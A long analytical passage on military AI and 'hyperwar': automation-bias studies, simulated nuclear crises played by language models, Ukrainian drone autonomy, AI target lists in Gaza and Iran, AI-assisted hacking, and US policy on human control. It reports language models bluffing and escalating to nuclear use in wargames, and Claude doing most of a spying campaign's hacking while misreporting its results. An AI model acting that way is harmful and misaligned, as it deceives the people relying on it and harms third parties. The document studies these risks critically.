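The paper is hard to find online, and much of the coverage repeats a single story in the *South China Morning Post*, which is a reason for caution. In January 2024 the same newspaper reported on an earlier PLA paper in the same journal, under a headline about a military laboratory connecting its AI to commercial language models. Shares in Baidu, the Chinese company that makes one of those models, fell by 11.5 per cent in a day. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* argued that the earlier paper showed no link between Baidu and the PLA.

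Huang's team reportedly admits that the system has some limits. It relies on a record of the commander's past decisions, so it has little data on new commanders, who are the most likely to need help. It was built for coasts, and Focus, a Ukrainian outlet, notes that nobody has tested it in cities or mountains.

### How well people check a machine's advice

A person still approves what the software proposes in DASH and, by CW Pakistan's reading, in the Chinese trial. How much protection this gives depends on how often the person catches the software's mistakes.

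Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest test in a military setting, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They registered their predictions in advance and recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI program.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly reluctant to follow the program. Those who knew a little relied on it too heavily, and this automation bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little skill overrate their ability. The difficulty of the task also affected people's trust, as did describing the adviser as highly competent.

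This suggests that a short introductory course could make sceptical officers credulous. But Horowitz and Kahn compared different people rather than following the same people as they learned, so their results don't show that training has this effect. Their participants were also members of the public answering questions at home. An air defence crew has far more practice and more to lose, although the Patriot crews of 2003 had practice and still trusted their system.

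Rules meant to keep reviewers alert can make them miss more errors. *Bias in the loop* reports an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions in a civilian labelling task. The researchers varied the quality of the first three suggestions, the pay for accuracy, and whether people who flagged a mistake also had to correct it. People who were already sceptical of AI caught more of its errors. Requiring corrections led people to accept more wrong suggestions, presumably because agreeing was less work. An army would create the same incentive if it required officers to justify in writing each target they rejected but not those they approved.

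In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people put in less effort of their own when the AI's prediction was confident. They also gave the predictions less weight than they deserved, mainly because they overrated their own judgment. A human check can therefore add mistakes as well as remove them. For example, an officer who reads "98 per cent hostile" may look at the picture for five seconds instead of 30, then wrongly overrule the program because of what he thinks he saw.

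The best arrangement Agarwal and colleagues identified was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and send the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's prediction. Suppose a program proposes 1,000 targets and is highly confident about 900 of them, and the reviewing officers have ten working hours between them. They would have 36 seconds per target if they reviewed them all, but six minutes per target if they reviewed only the 100 uncertain ones.

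Sheng, Liang and Song proposed a similar safeguard in *PLA Daily*. It works for fact-checking because false claims don't change in response to the software, but an enemy will study the software and adapt to deceive it. If 1 per cent of the 900 confident cases are wrong, the force attacks nine wrong targets without human review. If the enemy finds a decoy that raises the error rate to 10 per cent, the force attacks 90 wrong targets, with no drop in the program's confidence.

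None of these three experiments varied how long people had for each decision, which is the condition that matters most to the prediction of hyperwar. Swaroop and colleagues did vary it, in a 2024 study using logic puzzles. They found that time pressure changed which kinds of AI help were most useful, and that people who tended to over-rely on AI used the help differently from those who did not. Solving logic puzzles is very different from reviewing targets, however. A closer test would give officers the same set of proposed targets, including known errors, and randomly assign each officer 20 seconds, two minutes or 20 minutes per target. It would need to count good targets rejected as well as bad ones approved, because an officer could avoid approving any bad targets by rejecting them all.

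*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) calls the effect of generative AI on military thinking and decisions "unexplored", although the US Army has experimented with these tools for several years.

### Escalation in simulated crises

If officers come to rely on a program's advice, it matters whether the program tends to advise escalation. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games against one another. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action. The signal did not have to match the action, so a model could bluff.

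At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear attack was rare, but no model chose to give way to its opponent, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. In one game Claude, playing a declining great power, reasoned that it could not "afford to appear weak in the face of nuclear pressure". GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end, and kept losing because its opponents were willing to escalate further. It escalated sharply when told which turn would be the last.

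Payne takes the games as support for the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who argued that the side more willing to escalate gains the upper hand in a crisis. But a game's designer decides what a player gains by escalating. If a nuclear strike wins territory and the game leaves out consequences such as famine or mutiny, willingness to strike will look like an advantage. The effect of the deadline also depends on the rules. A player who knows that nobody can retaliate after the last turn has a strong reason to strike on it, but real crises have no announced last turn.

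Earlier results are now mostly of historical interest because the models are several generations old. In Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues' *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), copies of a single model played eight fictional countries over 14 simulated days. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, one of which began without any conflict. All five models escalated at times, often unpredictably, and built up their arms. A few runs ended in nuclear strikes. The researchers scored each run, counting a nuclear attack as 60 points and military posturing as 4. A different scale would have changed which model appeared most dangerous.

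Max Lamparth and colleagues, a group that overlapped with Rivera's, compared language models with people, which these studies did not do. They had 214 national security experts and language models of the time play the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The overall pattern of choices was similar, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes in their instructions affected them strongly. Yet when the researchers told a model that the players it was imitating were all pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, its choices did not change significantly. A model with this limitation is a poor substitute for real leaders, because governments change course when a cautious leader replaces a reckless one.

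There are other reasons to treat a model's move in a game as weak evidence about what a state would do. The move depends on the model's training text, which includes many thrillers and strategy books in which crises get worse, and on a prompt that describes the sort of power it is playing. A model also has no citizens to lose, while a government's decision passes through ministers, generals and allies who disagree, some of whom will stall. Software of the kind presented in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) lets models fill every seat in a game played in ordinary language, so a researcher could run Payne's crisis 2,000 times. This would show very precisely how the three programs tend to behave, but it would not reduce the uncertainty about how presidents do.

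The games are better evidence about the advice a president might receive. Rivera and colleagues thought armed forces were more likely to use models as advisers than to let them act alone, and that this would be safer. But they warned that people might come to carry out the advice with minimal deliberation, leaving the model in charge in practice. The drop in effort that Agarwal and colleagues measured makes this worry reasonable, although their participants' reluctance to follow the AI counts against it.

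### Games with human players

In a RAND wargame reported in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), players commanded forces that mixed crews and machines in a future East Asia where autonomous weapons were common. They chose how much freedom to give their own systems, and the speed of those systems led to escalation that nobody had intended. This resembles, on a small scale, the flash war that Altmann and Sauer describe. It shows that players found such an outcome believable, but it happened once, in a game without a comparison group, so it can't be used to estimate how likely that outcome is.

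Players also gave weapons more autonomy to show the other side that they were serious, because they would then have less chance to back down. This is a reason other than speed to remove people from decisions. The signal works only if the rival can see the autonomy setting and believes it, but Altmann and Sauer's point about the checkbox is that a rival usually cannot see it. Wong and colleagues expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wanted to de-escalate. They also thought that crewed forces might deter better than uncrewed ones, presumably because a government that puts its own people in danger has more at stake.

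A smaller RAND study came close to directly testing Allen and Husain's central claim about tactical combat. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial board game about battles between American and Russian companies, units of perhaps 100 to 200 soldiers. Some combat vehicles had remote operators and others were fully autonomous. The researchers wrote the rules and adjusted the odds of each engagement, so the game could show how officers would change their tactics if autonomous vehicles fought better, but not whether they do.

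### Whether a rival's choice changes people's minds

Scharre's argument implies that people who would rather keep control will give it up if a rival does. Researchers can test this by varying what they tell participants about the rival and seeing whether the participants' choices change.

*Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (Horowitz, 2016) reports two survey experiments with the American public. Respondents became significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they heard that other countries or armed groups were developing them, and much more willing to use the weapons when this would protect American troops. The public did oppose autonomous weapons, but its opposition depended on the circumstances, much as Scharre would expect. However, developing a weapon is a smaller step than giving up control of it, and the respondents would not have had to command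 the weapons.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* used people closer to real decisions. In early 2023 its researchers ran crisis games for players with at least ten years of experience in national security, and randomly varied what the players knew about a rival great power's use of AI. CSIS reported that this had no observable effect on the players' strategy, which tended to combine diplomacy, economic pressure and military moves. That counts against the idea that a rival's AI is enough to frighten experienced officials into drastic action. But the players did not have to decide whether to let their own weapons fire without approval, and people who stay calm in a crisis might still choose to allow it.

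In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, surveyed officers studying at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. He showed them descriptions of AI systems that differed in several features at once and asked which they would trust in strategic decisions. Their trust depended on a combination of the system's technical qualities, how a force would use it, and who oversaw it. This fits Horowitz's view that militaries care about reliability, but the survey does not show how much reliability officers would give up under pressure from a rival.

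A survey could put Scharre's question to officers directly. All of them would read about the same weapon, but some would be told that the rival requires human approval for every attack, and others that the rival has dropped this requirement. They would then say what their own side should do. Each combination of answers from the two groups would have a different interpretation in the two-player game.

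| If the rival keeps approval | If the rival automates | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Keep approval | Keep approval | Two automated forces look worse than falling behind |
| Keep approval | Automate | Fear of the rival is what removes people |
| Automate | Automate | Automation looks better whatever the rival does |

The last pattern would need a follow-up question, because officers could show it for two reasons. They might think that machines make better decisions, or they might think that machines make worse ones but be afraid of being the slower side, which is the prisoner's dilemma. A researcher could distinguish the two groups by asking whether they would accept a treaty that reliably kept people in control on both sides, since only officers in the dilemma have a reason to sign.

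## AI targeting, drones and cyber operations in recent wars

Nobody in those games and surveys had to give up control of a real weapon. In Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, armed forces have used AI to find targets or steer weapons onto them, and hackers have used it to break into computer networks. These cases are relevant to hyperwar only if speed was the reason people had a smaller role. So it matters which decision became faster, who still made it, and why a human step became shorter or disappeared.

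### Jamming and the last stretch of flight

The pilot of a typical small attack drone in Ukraine watches the view from its camera through goggles and steers it by radio until it hits something. Jammers near the target can drown out the radio signal, and hills or buildings can block it as the drone descends. Ukrainian engineers therefore added a small computer to the drone. The pilot marks a target while he still has a picture, and the computer steers the drone the rest of the way. Ukrainian soldiers call this "last-mile navigation".

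A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 18 seconds to cover the last 500 metres. That is enough time for a pilot to react many times, but only if he can see and his commands reach the drone. The pressure to automate therefore comes more from lost communications than from slow human reactions. Altmann and Sauer foresaw that a weapon without a radio link would have an advantage because there would be no link to jam, whereas Allen and Husain base their case on reaction time.

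A CSIS study, summarised in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, found that this guidance raised hit rates from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The study drew on interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, and manufacturers have a reason to quote high rates. But one company mass-produces a guidance module for $50 to $100, and even half the improvement would be worth that price.

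In 2024 Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enabled drones, about 0.5 per cent of the roughly two million drones it produced that year. AI-guided strikes rose tenfold in 2026, according to Ukrainian defence ministry figures reported in Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. The increase alone doesn't show how common such strikes are.

The ministry has also run more ambitious trials, in which each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it. The drone had to find the target itself, whereas with last-mile navigation the pilot does this. Success would show that software can find a vehicle, but a commander would also need to know how often it confuses a Russian vehicle with a Ukrainian one.

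Better target recognition does not necessarily reduce human control. CSIS found that the range at which drone software recognises targets in combat had grown from 300 metres to about a kilometre. If a drone is flying at 100 kilometres an hour, the extra distance would give a pilot who can still see its video about 25 more seconds to check what the software has found. The pilot could also use the longer range to hand control to the software sooner.

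Some Ukrainian units avoid jamming by controlling drones through a fibre-optic cable that trails behind them. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that these drones make up 70 per cent of those the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The cable carries the picture and the commands, so there is no radio signal to jam, and the pilot can steer until impact. The National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, but its choice shows that jamming does not force an army to automate. However, the length of cable a small drone can carry limits its range.

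### Drones that search for their own targets

Drones controlled by cable cannot reach the supply roads far behind the Russian front. In Teslova (2026), *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, Nick Brown, an analyst at the defence information company Janes, says Ukraine can send hundreds of Hornet drones towards a general area more than 100 miles away. Software trained on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment then directs them onto targets "as they find them".

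If nobody approves the individual attacks, the Hornet is much like the Harpy, Scharre's example of a weapon with people out of the loop. A person would choose the area and the kind of target, and the software would choose the vehicle. CSIS found no weapons on the Ukrainian battlefield that find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves. Brown's account is compatible with that finding if an operator still watches the video and confirms each target, but Brown does not say whether one does.

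Experts who insist that operators remain necessary may have only a limited role in mind for them. One expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* does not expect the operator to disappear in the short or medium term, but says the operator may only guide the drone to the right area, after which it searches for and identifies the target on its own. He worries that an error during an independent flight of 200 kilometres could make the drone a danger to civilians or friendly troops.

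Another analyst, Oleksii Hetman, points out in the same article that the software compares camera images with stored examples and does not understand a situation as an operator does. On a supply road, for example, a lorry full of shells may look exactly like one full of flour. An operator watching the same video might not be able to tell them apart either, but could know that an aid convoy was due that morning.

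The use of crewless weapons is weak evidence of autonomy, because people may be controlling them remotely. In April 2026 President Zelensky announced that Ukraine had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots, and that its ground robots had completed more than 22,000 missions in three months. But CSIS found that in a comparable operation near Lyptsi in December 2024, people steered the robots by remote control.

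### Interceptor drones

Air defence comes closer to the war that Allen and Husain predicted. According to Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, Russia attacked Ukraine on 28 August 2026 with seven missile drones and 96 strike drones, about 70 per cent of them jet-powered. Ukraine was sending more than 300 long-range drones a day towards Russia, and Zelensky wanted 1,000. To stop Russian drones cheaply, Ukraine flies small interceptor drones into them. A pilot usually steers the interceptor towards its target, and on some models software takes over for the final approach.

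Jet-powered drones give defenders less time to respond. Ukraine's Zvook network detects drones by sound from up to 4.8 kilometres away and warns commanders within 12 seconds. A drone flying straight at a listening station at 180 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 96 seconds, which leaves 84 after the warning. At 400 kilometres an hour, it takes 43 seconds and leaves 31. Crews deeper inside the country have more time because stations nearer the border have already detected the drone. But a crew near the front loses most of the time a person would have to choose a target and launch.

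Interceptors are therefore a counter-example to the claim that AI in recent wars has only produced longer target lists. They are machines fighting machines, and they are automated partly to react faster. This is still some way from a flash war. An attack drone that follows a preset route does not respond to the interceptor, so neither machine's decisions set off a chain of decisions by the other. The usual mistake is to hit the wrong drone, which destroys only a machine. In the two-player game, giving up control of this task does little harm, so a government could automate it early and still insist on human approval for attacks on people. If friendly helicopters are flying in the same airspace, there is again a case for requiring human approval of interceptions.

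### Target lists in Gaza

In Gaza, most of the controversy concerns software that proposes targets. The journalist Yuval Abraham described two such systems in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, relying largely on anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. The Gospel recommended buildings to target. Lavender estimated how likely a man was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, based on signs such as his contacts and how often he changed phones. In an April 2024 article, six officers told Abraham that the army relied heavily on Lavender early in the war, when the system marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

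One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly checking that the target was male, and that he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". At that pace, ten officers on 12-hour shifts could check all 37,000 names in less than two days. Staff had reportedly checked several hundred names by hand and found about 10 per cent of them wrong. If that error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 names were wrong, and checking the target's sex would have caught few of them.

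The 20 seconds covered only the approval of a name. Someone still had to locate the man, estimate how many civilians were with him and choose a bomb. Two officers said the army had decided in advance that, in the first weeks, it was acceptable to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. If so, people exercised judgment in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense, but they did it once and applied the answer to thousands of cases.

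A program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a targeted man entered his home, but the bombing sometimes came hours later. Officers told Abraham that the man had sometimes left by then, and nobody had checked again. Limiting the identity check to 20 seconds saved little time when the strike came hours later. A final check of his location might have saved his family.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and military orders. The officers did not dispute that a person approved the names, but they said the approval was often a formality. A rule requiring independent checks does not show that analysts carried them out. Records of how long each officer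 kept each file open and how often they rejected a name would do much to settle the dispute.

Officers described superiors who kept demanding more targets. The enemy's speed does not explain the short reviews, because Hamas had no comparable system and a name on a list could usually wait an hour. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that during the 2021 war a machine produced 100 a day. By the military's count, it struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, or about 430 a day. If the officers' accounts are right, the number of targets weakened human control there without any race to act faster than the enemy.

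### Maven over Iran

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to search drone video with software. It grew into Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines many kinds of intelligence and supports decisions about targets. On 28 February 2026, the United States began Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran. Senior officials said that Maven identified the most important targets in Iran and helped choose weapons for them, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

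Maven also worked with Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes a Washington Post report, based on unnamed sources, that the two systems suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. DefenseScoop, a defence technology news site, noted that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign as head of US Central Command, did not identify the systems his staff used. The Pentagon was then in a legal dispute with Anthropic over terms of use.

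Cooper said that humans "will always make final decisions" on what to shoot and when, and that AI could turn "processes that used to take hours and sometimes even days into seconds". A guest commentary published by RUSI, a London think tank, took this to mean that human deliberation was "compressed to the vanishing point". Cooper's words do not establish that, since a program could search a month of intelligence reports in seconds and an officer could then spend an hour on the results. But he did not say how long people took, so his assurance does not rule out a ten-second approval either.

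Other parts of the American system remained slow. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported in 2026 that planning each day's air sorties still followed a decades-old 72-hour timeline. AI could help shorten it, but the main obstacle was access to data rather than writing the software. Individual units kept much of the data in PowerPoint slides and spreadsheets they had designed themselves. Without that data, software cannot bring planning close to machine speed, as Allen and Husain expected.

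### Minutes of review per target

The reported number of US strikes in Iran limits how much attention people could have given each target. US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day and more than 13,000 by 9 April, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*, which cites Central Command. Cooper gave a total of 5,500 on 11 March, the twelfth day. Lacey says the campaign lasted 38 days.

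The number of people who reviewed those targets is not public. One possible benchmark is the XVIII Airborne Corps's 20-person team, which according to CSET used Maven to do what had taken 2,000 people in 2003. Suppose Central Command also had 20 reviewers, each working 12 hours a day on nothing else, with one person reviewing each target and nobody spending time on targets the team rejected. For the last column, suppose instead that one officer gave final approval to every target over the same 12 hours.

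| Period | Targets struck per day | Time per target, 20 reviewers | Time per target, one approving officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 1,000 | 14 minutes | 43 seconds |
| First 12 days | 458 | 31 minutes | 94 seconds |
| Whole campaign | 342 | 42 minutes | 126 seconds |

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the team rejected one proposal for every target struck, and an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each had to examine every proposal, the first day's 14 minutes would shrink to less than two and a half minutes per review. With 2,000 reviewers, each target could have had 24 hours of work. Staffs usually prepare fixed targets for an opening attack long beforehand, so officers may have studied some of the first day's targets for weeks.

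The figures are therefore compatible with either a careful or a cursory review. They do show that software need not reduce the attention people give to each target. If AI does most of the work of a 2,000-person staff, a commander can keep the staff and have them check the results. The commander could instead choose to use the software to cut the staff to 20, which would reduce human time per target by 99 per cent if the number of targets stayed the same.

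The average also measures only how much time was available. Twenty reviewers on the same shifts could have spent 34 minutes on each target Israel struck in the first 35 days in Gaza, but an officer could still have approved names in 20 seconds, as one told Abraham he did.

### The school in Minab

On the campaign's first day, American strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. By mid-October the Pentagon had not published its inquiry, and officials planned to withhold it until after the midterms. Accounts of what went wrong therefore come from journalists and a United Nations mission.

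The UN mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence it had not adequately verified, which placed a senior Iranian commander at the site. The mission saw no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission judged American forces reckless rather than merely negligent, because they knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. The mission reached a similar conclusion about a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd, though Central Command says it launched no strikes into that city that day.

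According to Bloomberg News, Pentagon investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and too much reliance on AI contributed to the deadly school strike in Minab. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that the Pentagon's own targeting platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency".

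If CNN's sources are right, the software displayed warnings that people ignored, much as the crew of the Vincennes overlooked correct data on their screens. This is compatible with Bloomberg's report, because officers may have trusted the list of targets while dismissing its warnings. A slower staff working from those old pictures could have made the same mistake, but people are more tempted to skip each warning when a system supplies 1,000 targets for one day.

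Heeding the warnings might not have taken long. Suppose that a second look at recent imagery takes ten minutes per target. Checking all 1,000 would take 20 people a little over eight hours, and less if only some had warnings. The United States chose when to start the war, so it could have begun checking the day before. The strike would have had a real deadline if the target had been a commander who might leave, as when Saddam Hussein was supposedly sighted in 2003, but the school building could not move. Nobody has shown that Iran was making decisions fast enough to take advantage of the delay.

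Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that a Ukrainian drone developer saw the strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The danger in Minab differed from that of a drone that picks its own target, however, because people could have stopped the attack at several points before launch. The UN mission's finding of recklessness concerns what those people knew and chose to risk, so it would stand whether a program or an analyst had first put the building on the target list.

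### Cyber operations

Computer attacks reached machine speed long before modern AI. The Slammer worm, which spread in January 2003, was a program that copied itself from computer to computer without anyone choosing the individual victims. In its first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. Researchers led by David Moore found that it reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

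Russia also used self-spreading malware in its conflict with Ukraine. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a destructive program, through updates to Ukrainian accounting software. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported that it brought down a large Ukrainian bank's network in 45 seconds. It then spread around the world, and its victims included the Danish shipping company Maersk and the Russian state oil company Rosneft. The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion.

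NotPetya fits Allen and Husain's definition of hyperwar best of these cases, although it used simple rules instead of AI. People made almost no decisions after its release, and the damage followed within seconds. Its makers could not call it back when it reached a Russian company, which shows that a force can lose the ability to stop an attack when it removes people from the process.

AI has since automated work that such programs could not do because a worm only repeats a fixed method of attack. This work, previously done by human hackers, includes examining an unfamiliar network, looking for a way in and deciding which files are worth stealing. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to do 80 to 90 per cent of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. Claude sent thousands of requests, often several per second. People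 chose the targets and intervened at perhaps four to six important points in each operation, such as approving the move from exploring a network to attacking it.

People made very few of the decisions in the campaign, which is what Allen and Husain's measure counts, but they still controlled the choices that mattered most to them. Claude also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic's account needs some caution, because it describes the company's own product and outside researchers complained that it gave few technical details. The campaign was also spying outside a declared war, against organisations defended mostly by people.

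When a software flaw becomes public, defenders need to patch it before attackers use it. Security companies publish averages for how long attackers take, but they measure from different starting and ending points, and attackers know of some flaws before the public does. Individual cases are easier to interpret. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw behind the WannaCry attack 59 days before the attack began in May 2017. In December 2021, attackers were exploiting Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, within about a day of its disclosure. Amazon reported in December 2025 that groups linked to China had tried to exploit another flaw, React2Shell, within hours of its disclosure.

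Three famous cases are too few to establish a trend. Log4Shell came a year before ChatGPT, so AI did not create the problem, but AI could make it worse by letting less skilled attackers turn a public description of a flaw into a working attack. Defenders can also use AI. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and repaired 43, taking an average of 45 minutes per task.

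A repair for a software flaw must be tested and installed as well as written. Suppose attacks begin five hours after a flaw is disclosed, a program writes the repair in 45 minutes, and a hospital takes ten days to test and install it. Writing the repair in one minute would not help the hospital. Only installing it automatically, without human testing, would beat the attackers. The opponent's speed therefore creates strong pressure to remove people from the process.

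But automatic installation can also spread a mistake to millions of computers at once, making it hard to reverse even if it may be easy to reverse on one. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike made an ordinary programming mistake, with no enemy involved, and sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Staff had to repair many of them by hand.

### Measuring the cases against the predictions

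Most of these operations automated one part of a task, and the reasons for doing so differed.

| Case | What software did | What people decided | Main reason for automating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian last-mile guidance | Steered the drone after the link failed | Which target to hit | Jamming |
| Hornet drones | Found vehicles in a distant area | The area, and possibly each target | Distance and jamming |
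| Interceptor drones | Guided the final approach on some models | Usually which drone to chase | Fast targets and scarce pilots |
| Gaza target lists | Proposed people and buildings | Whether to approve each, reportedly in seconds for some | Demand for more targets |
| Iran campaign | Proposed and ranked targets | Whether to strike, according to Cooper | Volume and pace |
| NotPetya | Spread and destroyed data | Whether to release it | Reach without further orders |
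| 2025 spying campaign | Did most of the hacking | Victims and the main steps | Saving skilled labour |

The campaigns in Gaza and Iran produced the longest target lists, but they are weak evidence for hyperwar. According to official accounts, a person approved every attack in both. If those approvals were given without real review, the campaigns might meet Allen and Husain's definition in practice. They would still not show that the pace of combat required such cursory approval, because a commander could have assigned more reviewers or struck fewer targets. Neither campaign involved two comparable automated forces fighting each other, so they provide no evidence on whether such forces would escalate by reacting to one another.

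The same objection applies to Chen's battlefield singularity, which also requires the pace of combat to limit the time people have to decide. If an officer has only 20 seconds because his superiors want hundreds of targets a day, they can choose to give him longer, whereas the time available to an air defence crew under attack from a jet-powered drone depends on the drone's speed. By this test, interception and some cyber defence have come closest to what Chen described, and the case for automation was already strongest for these narrow, urgent tasks.

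Ukraine is the best of the three wars for studying competition, because both sides have large numbers of drones and copy each other's methods. When Russian jamming cut the links between pilots and drones, some Ukrainian engineers responded with software and others with cable, and Russian engineers then had to counter each. Much of this competition takes place between battles, over weeks or months, and people make most of the decisions. A drone that steers itself for its last 18 seconds may win an engagement, but a side can improve its next 10,000 drones if it is the first to notice why its current ones are missing their targets.

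## Official commitments to human control and how firm they are

Admiral Cooper promised that people would always make the final decision on what to strike in Iran, but American policy on autonomous weapons does not require that. Governments' published rules show what they say they prefer, but Scharre's argument concerns governments that sincerely prefer human control and abandon it anyway. A rule is therefore firm only if a government would keep it after learning that a rival had dropped its own.

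### The American standard of human judgment

The American policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Their design must let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for UN talks, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term, because no single level of judgment suits every weapon. It added that human judgment does not require manual control, and that a commander who decides how, when, where and why to release a weapon may have exercised enough judgment.

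CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the 2012 version of the policy neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop", a phrase that appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. The 2023 revision, which Horowitz oversaw, kept the same standard.

The directive still requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended, or else stop or request an operator's input. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but several kinds are exempt from this review.

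| Weapon | Senior review |
|---|---|
| A missile fired at a target that a pilot chose | Not required |
| A supervised gun that defends a crewed ship or base against incoming missiles (such as the Phalanx) | Not required |
| A supervised weapon that defends an uncrewed vehicle or vessel against other machines | Not required |
| An autonomous jammer that disrupts equipment without physical force | Not required |
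| A drone that searches an area and attacks vehicles without approval | Required |
| Cyber weapons | Outside the directive |

American policy therefore already accepts the strongest part of the hyperwar prediction. When missiles leave a crew no time to approve each shot, a machine may fire if a person supervises it and it attacks objects instead of people. The 2023 exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is harder to justify by urgency, because no crew will die if the machine waits. The directive has also excluded cyber operations, another field where speed matters most, since 2012, as Horowitz confirmed to DefenseScoop (2023).

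The deputy secretary of defense can also waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense (2023). An obvious reason to claim such a need would be that a rival had just fielded faster autonomous weapons, so the waiver makes the rule weakest in the situation Scharre describes. A future secretary could also rewrite the whole directive without asking Congress.

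Outsiders cannot tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, or the Pentagon had granted waivers. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official said he could not comment on individual systems, according to Human Rights Watch (2023).

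### American doctrine and strategy in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting manual without announcing it. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a new chapter on the future describes a future move from systems in which a person starts each action to ones in which AI starts it and a person monitors. According to the chapter, the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

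This passage of American doctrine is close to Scharre's argument, and it is the best available evidence that the official preference for human control depends on what rivals do. But it describes a possibility, and the same document warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas". The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", though the Pentagon decides which decisions count as critical. That statement describes the present, so it is compatible with the doctrine's description of a possible future.

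In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive to take account of AI's new abilities. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) quotes his memo as calling for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The rule would be weaker if that phrase replaced the existing standard, because a swarm that obeyed a general's order to destroy every vehicle in a province would respect the chain of command even if no one had given much thought to the individual vehicles. The definition of an autonomous weapon could matter as much as the standard, since a narrower definition would exempt more weapons from review. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes continuing disagreement about what the term means.

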